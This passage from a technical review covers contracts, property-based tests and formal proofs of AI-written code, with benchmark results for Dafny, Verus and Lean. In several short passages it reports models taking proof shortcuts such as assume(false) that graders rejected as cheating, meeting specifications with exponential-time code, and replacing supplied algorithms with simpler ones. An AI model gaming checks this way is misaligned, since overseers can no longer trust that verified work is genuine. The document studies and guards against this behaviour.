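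Writing the stronger contracts took about five weeks, including preliminary testing. That was worthwhile for finding 62 additional faults in such a mature library, though data structures are unusually easy to specify. In a smaller trial, a bachelor's student spent 50 hours writing contracts for nine classes of a C# library, and an automatic testing tool then found nine faults. The researchers could not get the library's developers to assess these faults.

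Endres and colleagues tested whether a language model could write the postconditions, a task they called nl2postcond. They used two sets of faults. The first came from GPT-3.5's many different attempts at 164 short Python tasks. Some were natural mistakes, made when the model was asked for a correct solution, and others were deliberate errors the researchers had requested. With its best prompt, GPT-4 wrote postconditions that, when correct, caught on average 81% of the natural mistakes and 85% of all the faults. The natural mistakes were slightly harder to catch, which suggests that planted faults can make a contract seem more effective than it is.

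The kind of postcondition mattered more. Clauses that only checked the result's type, which were the most common kind, caught 14% of the natural mistakes, while clauses that required part of the result to equal a calculated value caught 82%.

The second set consisted of 525 historical bugs in human-written Java projects. Postconditions from GPT-4 and an open model, StarChat, could distinguish the faulty version from the repaired one for 64 of them, or 12%. The researchers already had tests that triggered each bug, so this result shows only that a postcondition could detect the fault once the code received the right input. A team would still have to find that input, and an existing tool that generated its own Java tests never reached the faulty code for 52 of the 64 bugs. At most 39% of GPT-4's Java postconditions compiled and passed all the tests on the repaired code, so a team that turned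 them on without review would have had many failed builds and false alarms.

### False alarms from a missing precondition

Endres and colleagues asked only for postconditions. That causes little trouble when every test input is valid, but CrossHair tries any input that the contract allows. Richter and Wehrheim illustrate the problem with a function that returns the largest prime factor of n. Its description assumes that n is greater than 1 and not itself prime. The nl2postcond method had produced a Python postcondition that amounts to this:

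```
n mod result = 0
for every i from 2 to the square root of result:  result mod i is not 0
```

The postcondition for a function that returns the largest prime factor of n requires the result to divide n and to have no smaller divisor from 2 upwards. When Richter and Wehrheim ran CrossHair with this postcondition on a correct program, CrossHair reported a bug at n = 1. But 1 has no prime factors, so it is not a valid input. Adding the missing precondition, `n > 1 and not is_prime(n)`, makes CrossHair discard it. The postcondition is also incomplete, because it does not require the factor to be the largest. For n = 12, it accepts 2 as well as the correct answer, 3.

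Richter and Wehrheim therefore had three models, GPT-5, GPT-4o and CodeQwen 2.5, write full contracts from the descriptions of the same 164 tasks. They call this NL2Contract. They counted a contract as sound if it allowed only valid inputs and CrossHair found no violation on the correct program within 60 seconds. They tested the contracts on faulty program variants that Endres and colleagues had collected. A model had written these variants, some with deliberate errors. A last test used 31 mistakes that people had made in solutions to programming puzzles and introductory coursework.

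| Range across the three models | Postcondition only | Full contract |
|---|---|---|
| Sound at the first attempt | 12–13% | 67–81% |
| Allowed invalid inputs | 76–82% | 10–12% |
| Model-written faulty variants caught | 11–13% | 69–74% |
| Mistakes found in people's solutions, out of 31 | 3–5 | 14 |

Most of the gain came from excluding invalid inputs. The third row counts only sound contracts, so the postconditions' low rate there largely reflects how few of them were sound. The rates in the last two rows are also based on ten contracts per function. A single contract from GPT-5 exposed a given mistake in people's solutions 39% of the time. The total of 14 is still respectable, because CrossHair could confirm only 19 of the 31 mistakes even with the reference contracts.

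On the human-written solutions, most of CrossHair's alarms were false when it had only postconditions, and most were real when it had full contracts. For example, one faulty solution converted a time on a 24-hour clock into the angles of a clock's hands, but mishandled times from 12:00 onwards. CrossHair found this fault with the input 12, 0, 0 when it had the full contract, but with only a postcondition it reported −1, −1, −1, which is not a valid time.

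The advantage disappeared with Pynguin, an automatic test generator, partly because it spent much of its time trying to satisfy the preconditions. It found 7 or 8 of the 31 mistakes with full contracts and 6 to 9 with postconditions alone. But the violations it reported were more often genuine with full contracts.

### Contracts on production code

*Grounding AI Agents in Contracts* (Tufano, McClure and colleagues, 2026), a Google study, used 90 bugs from the company's production systems, in C++, Java, Python and Go. Two agents running on the same model, Gemini 3 Flash, wrote tests for the affected files. One wrote them directly, while the other first wrote a document listing the preconditions and postconditions of every function, then based its tests on that. Neither agent saw the bug report or any existing tests. The researchers counted a bug as detected if the tests passed on the repaired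 code and failed when the bug was put back.

Over five runs, the agent that wrote contracts detected 63.2% of the bugs, 9.8 percentage points more than the agent that didn't. It caught 12 bugs that the other agent missed, and missed 3 that the other caught. On a single run, the rates were 41.1% with contracts and 36.9% without, a difference that could be due to chance. Writing the contracts increased token use by 38%, but that probably doesn't explain the whole gain, because three runs with contracts detected 56.6% of the bugs, while four runs without them used about as many tokens and detected 51.8%.

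A second model judged whether each document covered the behaviour that the bug violated. The tests detected the bug in 54.9% of runs where the document covered it (151 of 275) and 19.4% of runs where it did not (34 of 175). Some of this gap may exist because certain bugs are easier both to describe and to test. In 110 runs, the tests missed the bug even though the document covered the violated behaviour, most often because the inputs were too simple or the agent never tested some of the document's scenarios. In 20 runs, the assertions were too weak. A contract in English can lose some of its content when it is translated into assertions, a step that an executable contract avoids.

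A more serious limit is that both agents worked from the repaired code. A team looking for an unknown bug has only the faulty version, and a model may then describe the fault as intended behaviour. *FM-Agent* (2026) gives an example from the C compiler that Claude wrote for Anthropic. Claude Code wrote an incorrect specification when it worked from the body of a faulty function, but a correct one when it worked from the functions that called it. Google's study also did not specifically test AI-written faults, and it included only bugs whose repair changed a single source file.

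Granberry and colleagues tried contracts on code whose faults nobody had identified in advance. They did not record whether people or models had written the faulty code. Their agent, using Claude Opus 5.5, wrote contracts for 5,406 functions in 11 popular open-source web applications, which together contain over a million lines of Python. On its own, CrossHair could run only 4.5% of the functions, because most of them depend on a web framework and a database. After the agent built a simulated environment, CrossHair could run 81%.

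CrossHair reported violations in 2,113 functions, but the agent's audit accepted only 241 as real bugs. Most of the rest came from simulated data that the real database could not contain, or from other faults in the tools or contracts. Tests on the unmodified applications then reproduced 221 bugs that CrossHair had found. The model had found another 829 while writing the contracts, so stating what a function should do was also a productive way to review code.

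Simply asking the same model to look for bugs worked better overall and cost less. It found 1,824 reproducible bugs, but it missed 312 of the 1,050 that the contract method had found, including a third of those found by CrossHair. These were often crashes on unusual inputs. For example, one application checked that text was made of digits before converting it to a number. The superscript ² passes Python's digit test but fails to convert, so the server returned an error. One of the researchers reviewed a sample without knowing which method had found each bug and judged about 70% from each method to be real. For code that has no contracts yet, symbolic execution is therefore useful in addition to an AI review, but it is a poor replacement for one.

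Property-based tests have also exposed bugs in large, established programs. For *A Multi-Domain Study on the Effectiveness of LLMs at Writing Property-Based Tests*, Naziri, Qin and colleagues (2026) had models write such tests for ten programs, including PostgreSQL and PyTorch, and filed 180 bug reports. Of these, 44 duplicated other people's earlier reports. Maintainers had confirmed 65 of the others and fixed 23.

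### Faults in code that models wrote

*Specification Grounding Drives Test Effectiveness for LLM Code* (Haeri and Ghelichi, 2026) reports the most direct experiment on generated code. Claude Haiku 4.5 and Claude Sonnet 4.6 wrote 48 drafts of eight small functions from short requests. Thirty of the drafts had faults, none of them planted. Sonnet 4.6 then wrote tests for every draft, with different information each time.

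| What the test writer had, beyond the short request | Faulty drafts caught, out of 30 |
|---|---|
| Nothing | 0 |
| Instructions to plan the cases first | 2 |
| Twice as many tests | 3 |
| Instructions to test edge cases and invalid inputs | 18 |
| The specification as a paragraph | 27 |
| Instructions to write property-based tests | 28 |
| The specification as separate rules, one test for each | 30 |

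Doubling the number of tests barely helped, while adding the specification almost solved the problem. The study's design favours this result, because Haeri and Ghelichi wrote the tasks themselves and left important rules out of the short requests. The specification therefore contained information that the other test writers had to guess. When they removed the rules about invalid inputs from the specification, its tests caught only 6 of the 30. The benefit was also confined to this kind of fault, since the models made no mistakes in 45 programs for eight tasks where the algorithm was the hard part.

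The specification also prevented false alarms. On three trickier tasks, tests written without it rejected correct code in 33% of checks, while tests based on its rules never did. One task was to convert a positive whole number into a spreadsheet column name. When told to test edge cases, the model wrote a test that required an error for 0, although the request covered only positive numbers. The prime-factor contract contained the same kind of mistake. Two of the 15 sets of property-based tests had a similar problem, rejecting a correct program for reading Roman numerals because it accepted "IIII", which the specification allowed.

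Property-based tests may be worth combining with ordinary example-based tests. *Understanding the Characteristics of LLM-Generated Property-Based Tests in Exploring Edge Cases* (Tanaka and Tanaka, 2025) found that each kind of test caught 68.75% of the bugs in model-written code, and that together they caught 81.25%. These percentages equal 11/16 and 13/16, so the sample may have been very small.

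Jing and colleagues measured how well models write property-based tests for hard-to-reach faults. A model proposed 365 faults in 40 Python libraries, and people reviewed them. The libraries' existing tests missed every fault, and generic random inputs almost never triggered them. Working from the documentation, nine models found 42% to 83% of the faults when the prompt told them to use Hypothesis and cover all the documented behaviour. Claude Opus 4.8 found 81% with that prompt, but with a more open-ended prompt it stopped after exposing a single bug. An agent that tests generated code should therefore be told explicitly to write a property for every clause of the contract and to continue after the first failure.

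## Proving generated code against its contract

To prove a function correct, a verifier derives logical formulas, called proof obligations, from the code and the contract. If they are all true, the code meets its contract on every permitted input. `largest` has so few obligations that a person can check them by hand.

### The obligations for `largest`

This is the whole function in Dafny, which counts list positions from 0:

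```
method Largest(a: seq<int>) returns (r: int)
  requires |a| > 0
  ensures forall c :: 0 <= c < |a| ==> a[c] <= r
  ensures exists c :: 0 <= c < |a| && a[c] == r
{
  r := a[0];
  var i := 1;
  while i < |a|
    invariant 1 <= i <= |a|
    invariant forall c :: 0 <= c < i ==> a[c] <= r
    invariant exists c :: 0 <= c < i && a[c] == r
    decreases |a| - i
  {
    if a[i] > r { r := a[i]; }
    i := i + 1;
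  }
}
```

A Dafny `seq` cannot change, so the contract needs no clause to protect the caller's list. The `decreases` line states the loop variant. Dafny can infer one this simple, but somebody has to supply the invariants.

Let n be the length of the list, and write I(i, r) for the three invariants together:

$$I(i,r) \;:=\; 1 \le i \le n \;\wedge\; \forall c\,(0 \le c < i \Rightarrow a[c] \le r) \;\wedge\; \exists c\,(0 \le c < i \wedge a[c] = r)$$

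The invariants must hold before the first pass, when i is 1 and r is a[0]:

$$n > 0 \;\Rightarrow\; I(1, a[0])$$

The precondition gives 1 ≤ n. The only position before 1 is 0, so the remaining conditions reduce to a[0] ≤ a[0] and a[0] = a[0].

Each pass must also preserve the invariants. To derive this obligation, the verifier works backwards through the loop body. I(i, r) must hold after the pass. The last statement adds one to i, so I(i + 1, r) must hold just before it. The `if` statement may replace r with a[i], which gives two cases:

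$$I(i,r) \wedge i < n \;\Rightarrow\; \big(a[i] > r \Rightarrow I(i+1, a[i])\big) \;\wedge\; \big(a[i] \le r \Rightarrow I(i+1, r)\big)$$

In both cases i + 1 ≤ n, because i < n. If a[i] is greater than r, it is also greater than every earlier element, since none of them exceeds r. The new result then occurs at position i. Otherwise r is at least a[i] and still occurs where it did before.

When the loop ends, the invariants must imply the postcondition:

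$$I(i,r) \wedge i \ge n \;\Rightarrow\; \forall c\,(0 \le c < n \Rightarrow a[c] \le r) \;\wedge\; \exists c\,(0 \le c < n \wedge a[c] = r)$$

Since i ≤ n and i ≥ n, i equals n. Putting n in place of i turns the last two invariants into the postcondition.

Termination needs its own obligation. The variant n − i must shrink on each pass without dropping below zero:

$$I(i,r) \wedge i < n \;\Rightarrow\; 0 \le n-(i+1) < n-i$$

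Dafny adds obligations that nobody wrote down, such as that the index in a[i] is always within the list, which follows from 1 ≤ i and i < n. Verus also requires a proof that i + 1 cannot overflow. This is easy here because i is less than the length of the list, and that length fits in the integer type.

### What the solver does

Dafny and Verus pass the obligations to an SMT solver, usually Z3. The solver searches for values that make a formula true, so the verifier gives it the negation of each obligation. If no values satisfy the negation, the obligation is always true.

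When a[i] is greater than r, it becomes the new result. The solver looks for a counterexample to the claim that no examined element exceeds this new result, which would be a position k, no later than i, with a[k] > a[i]. If k is i, then a[i] > a[i], which is impossible. If k is earlier than i, the invariant gives a[k] ≤ r, and r is less than a[i], so a[k] cannot be greater than a[i]. These are the only possible positions, so the proof of this case covers every list without the solver examining any particular one.

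The difficult step is applying the invariant at position k. A `forall` statement covers unlimited values, so the solver has to select which ones to substitute, which it does by matching patterns called triggers. Here the expression a[k] in the negated claim matches a[c] in the invariant. If nothing useful matches, the solver may stop without an answer or run out of time even though the obligation is true. Somebody then has to add a hint, such as a lemma or an assertion that contains the right expression.

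Other hints select the kind of reasoning the solver uses. *VeruSAGE* (Yang, Neamtu and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of a function in an operating system's memory manager. The function takes a number w from 32 to 52 and computes 2ʷ − 1 by shifting bits. Two annotations make Verus treat the numbers as strings of bits. It can then prove that the subtraction never goes below zero and that the result is less than 2⁵².

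A Lean proof, by contrast, is an explicit chain of logical steps, and a small program called the kernel checks each one. Automatic tactics can find some of the steps, but a person or a model has to find the rest.

### One wrong character

Suppose a model writes `a[i] < r` instead of `a[i] > r`. The obligations for the start and end of the loop are still true, since neither depends on the loop body, and the loop still terminates. But the obligation for a pass now includes this:

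$$I(i,r) \wedge i < n \wedge a[i] \ge r \;\Rightarrow\; I(i+1, r)$$

For the list 3, 5, with i = 1 and r = 3, the left side is true, but the right side requires 5 ≤ 3, which is false. Dafny therefore reports that the loop might not maintain the `forall` invariant. It reports no error for the `exists` invariant, because the faulty function still returns an element of the list.

Other one-character faults break other obligations:

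| Fault | Result for 3, 5 | What the verifier cannot prove |
|---|---|---|
| `>` becomes `<` in the `if` statement | 3 | Each pass keeps r at least as large as every element examined |
| i starts at 2 instead of 1 | 3 | The invariants hold at the start |
| `<` becomes `>` in the loop test | 3 | The invariants imply the postcondition at the end |
| `i + 1` becomes `i + 0` | Runs forever | The variant shrinks, and r occurs among the elements examined |

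Three of these faults give the same wrong answer when tested on 3, 5, but each fails a different obligation. The proof still succeeds after a harmless change, such as the model writing `>=` instead of `>`, which makes the function behave slightly differently when two elements are equal.

### Calls are checked against contracts

When a verifier reaches a call, it uses the function's contract and ignores its body, as with `octuple`. For a call y := f(x), where f has precondition P and postcondition Q, it does two things:

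$$\text{prove } P(x), \quad \text{then assume } Q(x, y)$$

If a program calls `Largest` on the list 4, 9, 2, the verifier proves that the list is not empty. It can then assume that the result is at least as large as every number in the list and that it occurs in the list, so the result must be 9. Without the `exists` clause, the verifier could conclude only that the result is at least 9.

Ignoring the bodies of called functions keeps verification manageable in large programs. If the verifier followed each call into the body, and then into every function called there, the work could multiply at each level. With contracts, it proves each function once, however many callers it has. A model can replace the body of `Largest` with a faster algorithm, and only `Largest` needs a new proof. If the contract changes, the verifier has to recheck the callers too. For a recursive function, the verifier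 likewise assumes the contract holds for the inner call, provided that some variant gets smaller with each call. Otherwise a function could "prove" its contract by calling itself forever.

Yang, Neamtu and colleagues relied on this separation when they built 849 proof tasks from eight Rust systems, including operating systems and storage software. They put each function in its own file, with the contracts but not the bodies of everything it depended on. The files were still long, averaging 947 lines, of which 496 were specification. Programs in an earlier Verus collection averaged 32 lines, of which 8 were specification.

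The proofs also differed. Most of the small programs had a loop, and most of their proof text was loop invariants. The system tasks had one loop for every dozen functions, and their proofs depended mainly on lemmas and facts about the system's state. The loops they did have could be hard to prove, and one needed 149 lines of invariants.

### The repair loop

A model rarely has to get a proof right the first time. In the usual arrangement, it proposes code, invariants and lemmas, the verifier returns its error messages, and the model tries again. Bursuc, Ehrenborg and colleagues (2025), in *A Benchmark for Vericoding*, used a simple version, which amounts to this:

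```
prompt := contract and instructions
repeat up to 5 times
  answer := what the model writes for the prompt
  file   := the original contract, with answer inserted
  if answer contains no forbidden shortcut and file verifies
    stop: proved
  prompt := file and the error messages
```

The program inserts the model's answer into the original file, so the model cannot weaken the contract. It also searches the answer for shortcuts such as `assume(false)`.

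Models can prove much more code when they use the verifier's error messages to repair failed proofs. In May 2026, Xie and colleagues reported results from VeriContest, their benchmark of programming-contest problems in Rust. They gave GPT-5.5 the contract and correct code for 200 problems and asked for the Verus proof. The model proved 20.5% with ten independent attempts, compared with 48.5% when it had an initial attempt and up to ten rounds of repair. The gains shrank with each round, from 7 points between the first and second to 1.5 between the ninth and tenth.

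How much guidance an agent needs depends on the model. AutoVerus, an earlier system, assigns each type of verification error to a specialised agent and keeps whichever draft has the fewest errors. That rule can block progress on hard proofs, because splitting a difficult claim into several easier ones temporarily adds errors. VeruSAGE, which Yang, Neamtu and colleagues built on AutoVerus, has a planning step and accepts some drafts with more errors. It raised the success rate of OpenAI's small o4-mini model from 20% to 41%.

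The stronger model, Claude Sonnet 4.5, did best with almost no guidance. Yang and colleagues ran it in an ordinary coding agent with a copy of Verus and its library, a tool for detecting cheating and a one-paragraph prompt, and it completed the proofs for 81% of the tasks.

An agent may have to invent a loop invariant itself. One VeriContest function, for example, reverses a number's digits with a loop that moves them one at a time from `cur` to `res`. For 123, the pair goes from (123, 0) to (12, 3), then (1, 32), then (0, 321). The key invariant is that continuing from the current pair always leads to the expected answer. *Solving VeriContest with a Lean-Backed Rust Verifier* (Serbanuta, Xu and colleagues, 2026) reports that Claude Opus 5.5 found this invariant without seeing the benchmark's own proof. Claude's proof took about two minutes and three submissions.

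### Choosing code that is easy to prove

When a model writes both the code and the proof, its choice of code affects how hard the proof is. *P³* (Li, Yang and colleagues, 2026) illustrates this with finding the largest element of a list in Lean. One version recursively compares an element with the largest of the rest. Its proof follows the same steps, and the postcondition serves as the condition carried from one step to the next.

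The other, shorter version calls a library function that goes through the list keeping a running maximum, which starts at some value s. The postcondition does not involve s, so the model has to find and prove a more general lemma. For every s and every list, the result must be s or an element of the list, and it must be at least as large as s and every element. A model that writes the short version first may not discover that it needs this lemma until several proofs have failed.

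P³ has the model plan the program and proof together, including the invariants and lemmas, before writing either. With each of four models on three benchmarks, this raised the share of tasks solved by 4.6 to 11.2 percentage points over the better of two simpler methods. Part of the gain could have come from planning of any kind, so Li and colleagues also tested Opus 4.7 with a plan that covered only the program. Joint planning still did better, by 3.3 to 8.3 points.

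The code that is easiest to prove may satisfy its contract but be too slow to use, as with `Fast_Power`. Li and colleagues found that agents sometimes satisfied a specification with exponential-time algorithms, and the researchers added an English instruction about the expected method or speed to every task. A team that needs a fast algorithm should add a similar instruction and then measure the code's speed, because the verifier won't check whether the code follows the instruction.

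### Wrong proofs and wrong specifications

A sound checker accepts only valid proofs, so it doesn't matter whether an expert or an unreliable model wrote them. Suppose a model proposes the invariant that r always equals a[0]. This is true at the start but fails as soon as the loop finds a larger element. If the model instead proposes only 1 ≤ i ≤ n, the invariant is true throughout but too weak to imply the postcondition. Either mistake requires another round of repair, but neither causes the checker to accept faulty code.

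This guarantee depends on blocking the shortcuts a model may try in order to finish a proof. In *Vero* (Ye, Lou and colleagues, 2026), a benchmark of whole code repositories, 14% of the specifications GPT-5.5 left unproved were cases where the grader had rejected its proof as cheating.

The verifier cannot catch errors in the specification, because it treats the specification as the definition of correct behaviour. In an example from *Verified but Vacuous*, the postcondition of a maximum function allows any non-negative result, so the verifier accepts a body that always returns 0.

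Failed proofs can expose an unsound specification. Claude Sonnet 4.5 found one in Atmosphere, an operating system whose human authors had not finished all the proofs. A lemma stated that after the first element is removed from a list, the rest does not contain that value. After several failed attempts to prove it, the model tried the list [1, 1], saw that the lemma was false, and proposed requiring that the list have no duplicates. The model questioned five specifications in the same file, and the human experts agreed with it about all five.

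### Proving code that already exists

Success rates for AI-written proofs range from under 2% to 100%, mainly because they measure different tasks. The easiest to interpret are from tasks where the model is given a specification and code known to be correct, and only has to write the proof. Because the supplied code has no faults, these rates do not measure whether verification catches faults in generated code.

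Models' results on proof alone have improved very quickly. DafnyBench, a collection of 782 Dafny programs with their proof hints removed, has the longest record of this improvement. Bursuc and colleagues put the best result at 68% with Claude 3 Opus in June 2024 and 89% with Claude Opus 4.1 in September 2025. *AxDafny* reached 92.7% with Gemini 3.1 Pro in June 2026.

System software has been harder to prove. AutoVerus proved about 90% of 150 small Verus programs with GPT-4o, but only 20% of tasks from system software with o4-mini. In December 2025, the best rates on those system tasks were 81% for Sonnet 4.5, 64% for Sonnet 4, and 55% for GPT-5. Sonnet 4.5 also proved 83% of the tasks from Atmosphere, whose code was not public when the model came out, so memorised proofs do not explain the result.

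Human experts had written partial proofs for 17 Atmosphere functions. Sonnet 4.5 proved 16 of the functions when it could build on this work, but only 6 when it had to start from scratch.

Sonnet 4.5 had its worst results, 37%, on a controller for Kubernetes, a system that manages programs across many computers. The human proofs there often used an inductive invariant, which is like a loop invariant for the entire system. It is a condition strong enough that if it holds now, it will still hold after any possible next step. Sonnet 4.5 usually failed to find one.

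These scores go out of date quickly. On VeriContest, GPT-5.5 had the best rate for proof alone in May 2026, at 13.8% on the first attempt. By October, Serbanuta and colleagues at Asymptotic had proofs for the entire benchmark. Asymptotic makes Rust-Prover, which translates Rust code and its specification into Lean. Opus 5.5 proved all 1,325 theorems from 1,007 problems, 71% of them on the first official check. It could test drafts in Lean between checks, so the 71% is not comparable with GPT-5.5's 13.8%.

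In their second experiment, which is closer to the original test, they gave Opus 5.5 the Verus task for the 50 problems with the longest reference proofs. It proved 18 on the first attempt and 49 within ten attempts. The reference proofs had been public since May, so the model may have seen some of them in training. The Lean result is more convincing because no Lean proofs of these theorems existed.

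Smaller models can now do this work too. On a sample of ten of the theorems, Claude Haiku 5.5 proved all ten at medium reasoning effort or above. Its predecessor, Haiku 4.5, proved none of those it tried.

Agents can also prove many statements about repository code. *FORALL-LEAN-AGENT for Auditable Reasoning in Formal Mathematics and Software Verification* (Lwin, 2026) tested agents on 100 Lean proof tasks from 11 repositories, including compilers and type systems. Claude Code with Opus 5 proved 99 or 100, depending on the effort setting. Under a stricter rule that allowed only Lean's three standard axioms, the count was 87 or 89, partly because existing lemmas in some repositories rely on unproved statements.

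### Writing code and proof from a given specification

For generated code, the more relevant task is to write both the program and its proof from a specification someone else supplied. Bursuc and colleagues call this "vericoding", in contrast to vibe coding. Their 2025 benchmark for it is the largest, with 12,504 specifications. Each model had five attempts on most tasks.

| September 2025 | Dafny | Verus | Lean |
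|---|---|---|---|
| Best single model | 67.5% (Claude Opus 4.1) | 30.9% (GPT-5) | 17.9% (GPT-5) |
| Solved by at least one of nine models | 82% | 44% | 27% |

No single model achieved the often-quoted rates in the bottom row. The gap between languages has several likely causes. Dafny's integers have no size limit, while Verus requires proofs about overflow. The Lean in the models' training data was mostly mathematics, and models were shown the state of the proof only five times per task, whereas a person working in Lean sees it constantly. The specifications also differed, because models had translated many of them from one language to another. Bursuc and colleagues inspected a sample of successful solutions and found that about 9% of the specifications were too weak and another 15% were poor translations.

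The Lean figures are now out of date. The benchmark behind them included the 189 VERINA tasks, of which the best single model, Opus 4.1, solved 15%. In August 2026, Li and colleagues solved 77% of them with GPT-5.5, using joint planning and up to three hours per task. A plain agent with the same model solved 72%, so most of the improvement came from newer models and more opportunity to use Lean's feedback.

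The change is even larger on CLEVER, a set of 161 short Lean tasks. GPT-5 solved 3.7% of them in September 2025. In May 2026, *Isomorphism Is Not Enough* (Sosso, Arora and Spitters, 2026) tested agents based on Claude Opus 4.6, GPT-5.4 and Kimi K2.5, the best of which solved 92.3% of the tasks with sound reference specifications. The paper's audit found arguable errors in the specifications of 80 of the 161 tasks, so faulty specifications may have caused some of the earlier failures.

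Passing tests remains easier than completing a proof. *WybeCoder* (2026) measured both on tasks from CLEVER and VERINA as the number of model calls increased. The share of programs that passed their tests soon approached 100%, while the share with a complete proof rose much more slowly.

Results drop when several functions have to work together. Li and colleagues also built tasks from 108 open-source libraries, with specifications that connect several functions. For example, after a program stores a setting, looking it up must return the same value. Opus 4.7 did best, completing 22% of these tasks.

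Ye and colleagues tested agents on 43 repositories translated into Lean, with a limit of 90 minutes each. GPT-5.5 met 87% of the individual specifications when it wrote both code and proofs, but it completed only 27 of the 43 repositories, and 25 when the code was supplied. The specifications it could not prove tended to depend on the same few missing invariants, much like Sonnet 4.5's failures on the Kubernetes controller. In almost all the completed repositories, the agent reused a set of lemmas across several specifications.

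Agents sometimes proved more specifications when they wrote their own code. Ye and colleagues found five cases in which agents had replaced a hard-to-verify algorithm with a simpler, less efficient one. The agents proved all 250 specifications in those cases, compared with 201 when they had to use the supplied code.

### Starting from plain language

The hardest task is to write the specification, code and proof from an English description. In 2025, *VERINA* measured the three parts separately. With one attempt at each, o4-mini wrote correct code for 61.4% of tasks, a sound and complete specification for 51.0%, and a successful proof for 3.6%.

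VeriContest measures the complete process. *Verified but Vacuous* quotes success rates on VeriContest's LeetCode problems of 5.51% for GPT-5.5 and 1.88% for a single attempt by Opus 4.7. These figures apparently come from an early version of the benchmark. The revised version gives 6.76% and 3.58% across all 1,006 problems, again with one attempt each and no repair. *Verified but Vacuous* also describes a system of seven cooperating agents, using Opus 4.7 and a repair loop, that succeeded in 7.79% of its attempts on the LeetCode problems. This is a modest gain for a much more complex system.

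These low rates are roughly what the separate steps predict. GPT-5.5 wrote correct specifications for 57.2% of VeriContest problems, correct code for 97.5%, and successful proofs for 13.8%. If the steps were independent, it would complete all three for

$$0.572 \times 0.975 \times 0.138 \approx 7.7\%$$

of problems, close to the actual 6.76%. The same calculation for Opus 4.7 gives 3.3%, compared with an actual rate of 3.58%.

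Proof was the weakest step in May 2026. If agents can now prove nearly all correct solutions to such problems, as the October results suggest, GPT-5.5's rate would be about 56% by the same arithmetic, and most of the remaining failures would be wrong specifications. This projection is rough because a model's own code and specification may be harder to prove than the benchmark's. But the CLEVER audit also suggests that specifications are now a bigger problem than proof. Sosso and colleagues report that their best agent completed the whole process for 96.2% of the tasks whose premises were sound. The benchmark's main limitation was its reference specifications, about half of which were arguably wrong even though its authors had accepted them all.

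## Working out what is wrong when a check fails

When a run-time check fails, a clause was false on an actual input, so either the code or the contract is wrong. A failed proof is harder to interpret because the code and the contract may both be right. The proof may lack an invariant or a lemma, or the solver may have run out of time. Each cause needs a different repair. A model that rewrites the code when the only problem is a solver timeout may break a correct program.

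### An order for the diagnosis

AdaCore's *How to Investigate Unproved Checks*, part of the GNATprove manual, recommends looking first for wrong code or a wrong assertion, then for missing annotations, and only then for limits of the prover. This order makes sense because a single input that violates the check shows that the code or the assertion is wrong, and more work on the proof can't fix that.

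| What is wrong | Sign | What to change |
|---|---|---|
| Code | A permitted input gives a wrong output and makes a clause false | The code |
| Contract | A clause is false although the output is right, or the function should never receive the input | The contract, with approval |
| Missing invariant, lemma or postcondition of a called function | Tests pass, but the stated conditions allow a state that breaks the clause and never occurs in a real run | The supporting conditions |
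| Solver | No bad input or state turns up, and the result varies with the time limit or random seed | The way the proof is arranged |

The first step is to run the code with the contract's clauses switched on as runtime checks. If `largest` returns 0 for the list 0, 1, the code is wrong. If a clause rejects −2 as the largest of −5, −2 and −10, the contract is wrong. If the function fails on an empty list, it needs a precondition.

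If no input breaks the clause, an invariant or a called function's contract may leave out a fact that is obvious from the code. Suppose the Dafny version of `largest` is missing the invariant that no examined element exceeds `r`. The function still returns the right answer for every list. But for the list 3, 5, the remaining invariants allow the loop to end with `i = 2` and `r = 3`, because 3 occurs in the list, and the postcondition is false in that state. A real run ends with `r = 5`, so the fault is in the invariants.

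Petiot, Kosmatov and colleagues (2015), in *Your Proof Fails?*, automated both steps for C programs. Their tool first searches for an input that breaks a clause when the program runs normally. If it finds none, it replaces a loop with code that gives the loop's variables arbitrary values, and keeps only the values that satisfy

$$I \wedge \neg B$$

where I is the loop invariant and B is the test that keeps the loop going. If one of these states breaks a later clause, the invariant is too weak. The tool treats calls similarly, allowing any result that the called function's postcondition permits. It replaces one loop or call at a time before trying them all together, so it can often identify which contract is too weak. If it explores every path both ways and finds nothing, it attributes the failure to the prover. Many programs have too many paths for that, but the user can limit the search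 to, say, arrays of fewer than five elements.

Petiot and colleagues tested the tool by planting faults in the code and annotations of 20 short programs, one fault at a time. The verifier could not prove 848 of the resulting versions. For 776 of them, the tool found an input on which the code and its annotations conflicted. It found a counterexample for another 48 in the second step, so it explained 97% of the failures. The faults were mechanical, such as a changed operator or a deleted clause, rather than mistakes made by models. The experiment also barely tested the diagnosis of solver problems.

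An invariant can be true on every run and still be too weak to prove on its own. Suppose a loop starts a counter at 0 and adds 2 on each pass. The invariant "the counter is not 5" is always true, but 3 also satisfies it, and the next pass would turn 3 into 5. The proof needs the additional invariant that the counter is even.

Wesselink, Huizing and van de Wetering (2026), in *LLM-Assisted Verification in Dafny*, test whether a loop's invariants are missing a condition before they attempt a proof. Their tool takes a state from a real run, alters some values, and checks whether the invariants still hold. If they do, it executes one pass of the loop and checks them again. If the second check fails, a condition is missing. The researchers used this test while verifying 37 published algorithms with help from Claude Opus 5 and 5.5.

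### Signs of a solver problem

Dafny reports which assertion it cannot prove, but when it runs out of time it normally names only the function. Dafny's guide to difficult proofs therefore recommends checking each assertion separately to find the slow one. Dafny can also repeat a proof with different random seeds, which change the arbitrary choices the solver makes during its search. If the proof succeeds with even one seed, the statement follows from the available facts, and the failures with other seeds come from the solver's search. Common causes of such failures are multiplying two variables and converting between whole numbers and strings of bits.

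A proof can fail because the solver lacks a fact, which a hint such as a lemma can supply, or because it has too many facts. In the second case, hiding irrelevant definitions prevents useless steps. When Wesselink and colleagues verified the Lengauer–Tarjan graph algorithm, 36 obligations in the main function timed out. Hiding the definitions and proving the necessary facts in separate lemmas removed all the timeouts and cut the solver's work by 93%. Verus' *Checklist* also recommends breaking a proof into pieces if it exceeds its resource limit or fails after an unrelated change.

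Giving the solver more time is the easiest remedy to try, and AdaCore suggests raising GNATprove's effort level until a further increase proves nothing new. But *Schwarz* (2026), which describes a verification system for AI agents, argues that long time limits delay feedback and obscure the cause. Its system stops early by default and shows the agent the one formula that the solver could not prove. It seems best to keep the limit short while the cause is unknown and raise it once there is reason to think the statement is true.

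Sometimes none of this works because the statement is false. Wesselink and colleagues had seven failures left after trying every technique for helping the solver. They then tested the seven statements on more inputs and found that all were false. The last step of the diagnosis is therefore to repeat the first and test the statement again, on more inputs.

### Turning a failed proof into a test

When a proof fails, the solver often has specific values that break the obligation, but they may be scattered over hundreds of lines in a format for specialists. Huang and colleagues, who planted the early-stopping fault in `largest`, built a tool called Proof2Test to turn these values into a test. For the faulty function, the solver first produced a list of 11,800 numbers ending in 0 and 5. Proof2Test obtained smaller counterexamples until it reached the list 0, 1, and then generated a test that amounts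 to this:

```
a := [0, 1]
result := largest(a)
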